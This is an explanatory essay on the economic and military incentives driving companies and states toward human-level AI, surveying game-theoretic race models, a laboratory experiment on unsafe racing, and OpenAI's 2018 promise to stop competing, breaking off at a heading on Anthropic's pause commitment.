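# Economic and strategic incentives to build human-level AI, and how they undermine agreement on safety

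## What human-level AI would be worth and what a safety agreement would require

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most cognitive work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build one or both, and governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Many of the people involved say they would rather go more slowly and carefully, but most keep going because they expect a rival to get the rewards if they slow down alone.

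Definitions of human-level AI are loose. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that people differ so much in ability that there is no single "human level". OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, its contract with Microsoft used a simpler test, which was whether the AI earns OpenAI $100 billion. A treaty limiting AGI would need a definition that inspectors can apply, and neither of OpenAI's would help much.

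The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with Microsoft and Amazon as large investors and partners. In China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The US and Chinese governments regulate these companies and buy from them, and are also each other's rivals.

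### The rewards

The commercial reward comes mainly from replacing labour. To an employer, a tool that helps a worker is worth a fraction of a salary, while a system that does the whole job is worth close to the full salary. Aguirre puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, a substantial part of it wages, so a developer that captured even a modest share would take in trillions of dollars a year. Because the system is general, its owner can sell it to every industry at once.

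People often put the total value of human-level AI at $10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives that figure as a rough net present value, which is what all the future income is worth today when later years count for less. The figure comes from Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), which supposes that AI raises everyone on Earth to a living standard now found at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. An extra $674 trillion every year, for ever, discounted at 5%, is worth $674 trillion / 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion. The value drops to $9.4 quadrillion if the gain phases in over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Russell has since used a figure of $15 quadrillion, according to Shortform's *The Man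 Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview.

This figure is for the whole world and is not a forecast of one company's profit. Russell explicitly set politics and economics aside, and competition could pass most of the gain on to customers. An investor would probably also want more than a 5% return, and at 10% the figure halves. Still, only enormous corrections would make the incentive small, since even 1% of $10 quadrillion is $100 trillion.

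By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of this and Meta for over $800 billion. These commitments are on top of the more than $1 trillion that big tech had already spent by July, when Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, expected another $745 billion in 2026 alone. The $3 trillion figure is hard to interpret because it combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, the companies report their commitments in different ways, and some of the money has nothing to do with data centres. None of it is specifically a bet on human-level AI, since the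 same buildings serve today's products.

With those caveats, $3 trillion is about 0.02% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion estimate, so spending it can look reasonable to someone who thinks that value is attainable. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. But the commitments now discourage restraint, because a company with a 30-year lease owes the rent whether or not it trains a bigger model.

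AI systems could advance science by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and improving the models that predict how a protein or a climate will behave. Aguirre lists what enthusiasts hope for: cures for most diseases, an end to ageing, and fusion power. Russell's figure excludes these gains because he assumed only that AI would apply existing technology more widely. The scientific reward depends less on coming first than the others do, because a cure works just as well if a rival finds it. It also may not require AGI. Aguirre argues that narrower, controllable tools could deliver much of it, and Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If they are right, a limit on AGI would hold science back less than it seems to. But Scientist AI was still a research plan in 2025, so a government deciding whether to slow down can't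 rely on it.

The military reward is the most speculative and probably the hardest to get governments to give up in an agreement. They fear that the first state to build very capable AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Perhaps AI that improves AI would turn a head start of a few months into a lead of several generations of weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the jump in capability would have to be very fast, or rivals would keep pace, and that it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. A government can worry about this outcome without thinking it likely. Aguirre says that some military leaders privately ask how to get the technology first rather than how to avoid its risks, but gives no source.

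### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two developers, or two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint is slower because safety work takes time and computing power. This assumption, called the safety-speed trade-off, is standard in the literature. The payoffs below are only illustrative. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
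| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides prefer joint restraint, at 3 each, to a joint race, at 1 each. But whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Unilateral restraint, where one side slows while the other remains free to race, earns 0, the worst payoff in the table.

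Now suppose that any race, whether one side or both take part, carries a 15% risk of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 20. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 for each side, even one that held back. The part of this risk that a developer's speed imposes on everyone else is a hazard externality. Subtracting 3 from both sides' payoffs in every cell where at least one side races gives a different game.

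| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 3 beats 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, since −2 beats −3 and the danger exists whether or not A competes. In this game, called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

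The switch comes when the expected loss exceeds 2, the lone racer's gain in the first table. Above that point, A needs less confidence that B will hold back as the expected loss grows. If L is the expected loss, A should hold back whenever it puts the chance of B holding back above 1/(L − 1). That threshold is 50% at a loss of 3 and only 20% at a loss of 6.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine, so they think checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible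 AI Development* (2019) applies the idea to companies and adds that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt.

The result depends on payoffs that the authors choose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arrives at a trust dilemma only after raising the value of cooperation from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation lowers the risk of war. That judgement may well be right, but someone who rejects it would be left with a different game.

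Roussel and colleagues do better by calculating how bad losing control must seem before states would pause. In their model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about what winning takes, their formulas imply a forced race as long as each state rates the cost of losing control below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 5.9, so reducing what the winner gains makes a pause easier to reach, as does greater fear of losing control. When one state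 is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues also think that governments' fear of losing control is rising, but the evidence for this is thinner, mostly public statements, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Their model is useful even to readers who disagree with that campaign.

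Fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a country from building superintelligence, though. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse that decision, even if American leaders still saw a 10% chance of losing control.

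Charles Jones, an economist quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), argues that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies action on a large economic scale. US regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. A company deciding how fast to train its next model doesn't bear that cost, because nearly all of the loss would fall on other people. The public's incentives can easily match the second table while the developers' incentives still match the first.

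### An early comparison with nuclear weapons

Shulman and Armstrong made most of this argument in a 2011 outline comparing a race to advanced AI with the race to the atomic bomb. They had in mind AI that can replace humans in almost every field, including AI research.

Shulman and Armstrong saw one way in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, which is that developing it is itself dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, checked whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe. With AI, many scholars think the risk is far from trivial. An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to a few. Shulman and Armstrong added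 that the most optimistic or reckless competitors would tend to take the lead.

AI also has very large civilian benefits. The same technology serves civilian and military ends, and each advance brings economic and humanitarian gains long before any catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They had more hope for agreements that allowed slower, more careful development and shared the proceeds.

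Compliance with an AI safety agreement would also be harder to check than compliance with a nuclear one. A nuclear bomb needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research, they wrote, needs only skilled people and computers. Monitoring would therefore have to be extremely intrusive. Violations would be harder to punish too, since a state that secretly won the race might be strong enough to withstand sanctions.

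They concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The gain is larger because a single reckless AI project could endanger every state, while one more nuclear power is a tolerable threat as long as deterrence holds.

The second half now holds only in part. In 2011 it was reasonable to imagine a secret project with modest hardware. Today's frontier developers need data centres so large that rivals can observe the construction from outside, as Katzke and Futerman note. They also argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is harder to accept when commercial companies are ordering trillions of dollars' worth of much the same facilities, because inspectors may easily find a data centre without knowing what is running inside it.

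### The terms of an agreement

Negotiators would first have to settle who the agreement binds. A government can impose a common rule on all the competing companies in its own territory, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. If a rule leaves out one capable rival, everyone else has to hold back while that rival can keep building.

The parties to a safety agreement would also have to specify what it limits. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Roussel and colleagues model a complete pause on superintelligence. A milder option is pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A narrower limit sacrifices less science and revenue, but the parties have to put more trust in their judgment about where to draw it.

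Verifying that each party complies raises a problem familiar from ordinary arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure of compliance, but a state that shows them too much gives away military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research into why arms treaties are rare, think this problem rules out controlling AI in general, and that only the most advanced projects could be controlled.

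Finally, an agreement needs a penalty for breaking it. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2 on a lone racer would remove the temptation to cheat on a rival who holds back. Fines of that relative size are conceivable for companies but much less so between states. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to national survival. The penalty also has to take effect before the cheating succeeds, because it may be impossible to punish a state that has already won.

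## The 2013 race model and a 2026 experiment on unsafe racing

A developer in a race can skip one safety test or all of them, and the danger depends on how much it skips. A simple choice between restraint and racing leaves this out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competing teams that each choose how much safety to give up. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford released it as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it or respond to it.

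### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability (its skill and resources) and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

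A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity includes anything a team loses by coming second. A company that expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins has high enmity, even if the two companies' staff are friendly with each other. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the size of the winner's advantage plays the same role.

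Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too safe, the second team can overtake it by taking more risk. The limit on the leader's safety level s follows in four steps.

1. If the second team lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e).
2. To overtake, it has to make up the lead, so it must set its own safety level just below s − d.
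3. If it does overtake, it expects a payoff of just under s − d, because its safety level is now the chance of success.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team would expect 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

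The table shows how the leader's safety level changes with its lead and with enmity.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity. If the top two teams are level, the leader takes no precautions unless enmity is exactly 0.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra, but they don't mention that d/e is only the safest of several stable outcomes. In the example, the second team could set its safety level at 0.1, which would force the leader down to 0.3 to stay ahead. Neither team could then gain by changing its choice alone. But a second team that chose 0.1 would risk winning a race it would rather lose, and 0.2 is never a worse choice for it. If neither team bluffs, the paper's answer is therefore the sensible one.

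### What makes the race more dangerous

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When it is low, risk-taking matters more. They solve the model for three cases: no team knows any capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, and all capabilities are public. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

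| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nothing known | Only own known | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Policy can change enmity more easily than any other part of the model, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries. Pledges to share profits would also lower enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies them with the public-information version of the model.

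The risk depends at least as much on how far skill, rather than skimping on safety, decides who wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, cutting the maximum capability from 2 to 0.5 raises the risk from 42% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about this, because the technology largely determines it, though funders could favour research approaches in which skimping on safety gives teams little advantage.

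More teams usually means more danger. When capabilities are public, the top two teams are likely to be more closely matched in a larger field, so the leader has less room for safety. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

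Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more divided industry is more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms in the model race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

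The most surprising result is that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When no team knows where it stands, giving up a little safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and if skill matters enough, that gain isn't worth the added risk. When capabilities are public, a team that is just behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. The leader knows this too, so it cuts safety first. Public information does help when the gap is wide, because the leader can then be more careful, but on average across all possible gaps, total ignorance is safer.

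Total ignorance isn't realistic, though, because a developer knows something about its own models. The practical question is whether it should also know about its rivals' models, and the answer varies in the 2013 model. In the last row of the table, public information is safer, with a risk of 67% against 78%.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that whether public information makes the race more dangerous also depends on luck. In the 2013 model, the side with the top score always wins, however small its lead. The 2023 model gives the lower-scoring side a chance of winning that shrinks as the gap grows. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees a win. Research on new kinds of AI probably involves a good deal of luck, so the 2013 result is a weak argument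 for keeping capabilities secret.

### Testing the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is probably that each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of the threshold, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

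Two firms that advance exactly with the threshold run no risk, but their profits grow more slowly than if both raced. In the simplest version, where the risk above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by pacing once the yearly risk is larger than the growth they give up. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and by 6% with pacing, the break-even risk is 4% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. A firm may therefore hold back to protect its own profits, without any government rule and even if it doesn't care about harm to others.

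They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, teams can use information about each other only to race more effectively. Openness becomes valuable once they can also use it to match each other's restraint. This second situation seems closer to that of today's frontier developers, which release new models several times a year and watch each other closely.

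The model also assumes a single winner. Several AI companies already earn large revenues, and a company in second place can do well. Setting enmity below 1 captures some of this, but the model leaves out income earned before the race ends. A developer with a profitable product may have something to lose from a scandal long before anyone builds human-level AI.

The race model also assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, in which each unit of safety lowers any team's score by one unit. Some safety work, such as a long round of testing before release, slows a developer down. But training an AI system to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the race model overstates the temptation to skip such work. Even so, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of racing laboratories, calls the trade-off a familiar mechanism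 and focuses on measuring the size of the pressure.

Finally, the model assumes that a disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0, which fits human extinction but not smaller accidents. If an accident mainly hurts the public and the company survives it, the temptation to cut corners is stronger than in the model. If it mainly ruins the careless company, the temptation is weaker.

### A race with many rounds

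Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his co-authors mostly study accidents that hurt the developer responsible. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race with many rounds, in each of which every player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE development. SAFE costs 1 unit and moves a player forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves a player further, 1.5 steps in the main example. Each round, the players share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. A player who always chooses UNSAFE has a fixed probability of suffering a setback and losing everything. Choosing UNSAFE half the time halves that probability.

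Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is much larger than the income from each round, and the outcome depends on two thresholds.

The first threshold is the setback risk above which the players would be better off if all of them were safe. Two UNSAFE players finish 1.5 times as fast as two SAFE ones, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid a setback. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

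The second threshold is the setback risk above which safe play spreads. Two players of the same type split the prize, but an UNSAFE player takes all of it from a SAFE one. In a population split evenly between the two types, at a speed of 1.5, SAFE players do better only when the setback risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would gain from safety, but UNSAFE play takes over. At a speed of 2, this dilemma zone runs from 50% to 83%.

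Copying the opponent's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help in short races. An opponent that starts UNSAFE is already ahead by the time a player copies it, and keeps that lead to the end. As competitors are added, the dilemma zone extends to higher levels of risk, until none is high enough to make safety spread by itself. This happens because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE player, who wins.

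In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so SAFE play is common and the risk of being caught effectively deters UNSAFE play. Detection has little effect in a short race, where a player who is caught loses only that round's income. Companies that think human-level AI is two years away should therefore be harder to restrain than companies that think it is thirty years away.

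Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave UNSAFE play alone when the setback risk is below 33%, since speed then benefits everyone. But the model measures welfare by the players' average earnings, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to human-level AI, which could also harm people outside the race. A 30% risk of global catastrophe is not acceptable to the public, even if a start-up's investors may accept the same risk of bankruptcy.

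Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the players in a network and find much less UNSAFE play when a few players have far more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on those few. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the advice may apply better to the wider industry.

### Rewards and penalties

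*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets SAFE players punish or reward others for how they play. A punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has just played UNSAFE. A company might punish a rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder gives up speed to help another SAFE player go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge.

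Punishment works even when it greatly slows the punisher. If it is strong enough to stop an UNSAFE rival completely, SAFE players prevail throughout the dilemma zone, even though the punisher stops too. But when the risk of a setback is low, penalties that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppress fast development that would have left the players better off.

Rewards help only if they add more speed to the receiver than they take from the giver. At an UNSAFE speed of 1.5, a reward that adds 1 to the receiver's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the risk level at which rewarders do as well as UNSAFE players from 78% to 67%. Rewarders stay rare, because SAFE players who accept rewards without giving any do better. But rewards don't discourage harmless speed, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows how large the risk is, and prefer penalties when it is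 clearly high. For human-level AI, penalties seem better even when the risk is uncertain, because the possible harm is so large.

In both cases the players must be able to see whether a rival's last move was safe. That is hard with real AI companies because they do much of their safety testing in private.

### Testing the race on people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 of them finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

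In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw what the other had done. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level.

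Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%). The table shows players' expected earnings over a whole race if each stuck to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
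|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, the game is a trust dilemma. At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move was often a good idea. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, it added about a 7% risk of a setback and could turn a tie worth 50 into a win worth 100. So a fair amount of Unsafe play doesn't prove that players were reckless.

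Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates were 56.4% and 55.8% respectively. They also expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more often, but found no link.

They added the 10% group later, and its rate was somewhat higher, at 64.0%. One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers ran the three groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

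The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the predictions had failed. In the 2,888 decisions they analysed from the second round onwards, the clearest pattern is that players followed their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this effect may only reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks. In a different regression that allows for such pairs, the estimated effect fell by more than half and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

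The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind (p = 0.048), but this result is not significant without an adjustment for the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, however, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

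Part of the difficulty is that both players move in every round, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits of the more cautious players who end up there. It is only weak evidence that laggards cut corners, though that may still be true. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, predicts that they do when hostility is high and the gap is small.

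People's choices also changed much less sharply with risk than theory predicts. In a simulation like the earlier ones, nearly all play is Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, but only about 2% is Unsafe when it is 90%. The researchers could match the human results only by adding a lot of random behaviour to the simulation.

AI models are poor stand-ins for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model's behaviour also varied less than people's did. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could state the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to track the race.

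### From the laboratory to companies

In a laboratory game, researchers can give every player the same rules and record every move, which they can't do with real companies. This experiment suggests that people may take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking, even when they would bear the consequences of a setback themselves. If executives react the same way, one developer's decision to skip safety work could lead others in the industry to do the same, as could a credible promise of restraint.

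There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be the same size in companies. The participants played for a few pounds over about twenty minutes. A company has a board, investors, lawyers, regulators and a reputation, and many people argue over its safety decisions. Its rivals' choices are also much harder to see than a button marked Safe or Unsafe. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than the participants, but the far larger prize would push it to be less careful.

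The design also leaves out two things that matter most for human-level AI. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour. Testing that would require a control group of participants who develop the technology without a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so there was no hazard externality. If bystanders also lost money from a setback, researchers could see whether people take less care when others bear part of the loss.

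## Promises to hold back at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in writing to hold back under certain conditions, when the promise required little of them. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with a careful rival that was closer to human-level AI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, said in 2023 that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had left its promise out of a new statement of principles, and Anthropic had replaced its own with a weaker one.

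### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and published its Charter in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

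In the 2013 race model, the leader would be safer if the second team dropped out. Suppose the second team is 0.1 behind the leader, the third team is another 0.2 behind, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.3 and that safety level rises to 0.6. Any help from the second team would widen the lead further.

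But the clause has large gaps. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and has better-than-even odds of success, so it can always find a reason to keep competing. Nobody outside the company can enforce the promise. The clause also doesn't apply when OpenAI is ahead, which is when its own restraint would matter most. Even when it does apply, the rival has to accept the help, and competition authorities may object if two of the largest companies in a market agree to stop competing.

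The Charter also describes pressures against holding back. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and that it expected to need substantial resources.

### OpenAI's need for capital

Donations couldn't pay for those resources. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

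A cap of 100 times is generous, but OpenAI treated it as a safety measure. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company explained that the cap was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing a dangerous system. It listed the Charter clause as another way to align its incentives with a good outcome.

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

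The crisis didn't test the Charter clause, because the directors didn't give safety as their reason for removing Altman and nobody tried to use the clause. But the same board would have had to invoke it. Employees and investors would have lost far more if OpenAI had stood aside for a rival than if it had lost Altman, and they could have threatened to leave in the same way.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about 26% and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained some protections in return for not opposing the change. A safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors must put the mission ahead of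 shareholders' returns in decisions about safety and security. These protections could block a dangerous product, but they don't require OpenAI to stop competing with other developers.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, follows the changes year by year and finds that the 2024 version kept only one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI came to care less about safety, because the 2018 Charter words the mission in nearly the same way, also without "safely", and deals with safety in a separate commitment.

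The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 matter more. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and found that the promise to step aside was missing. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is a real argument against the promise, because helping the leading project would concentrate AGI in one place, but it is also convenient for a company that sells access to AI.

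As far as its public documents show, OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the clause. The Charter was still on its website in late June 2026, two months after the new principles. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an outside post that called on OpenAI to honour the clause in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't closer to AGI, or isn't careful enough, and the clause leaves both judgements to OpenAI.

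### Anthropic's promise to pause

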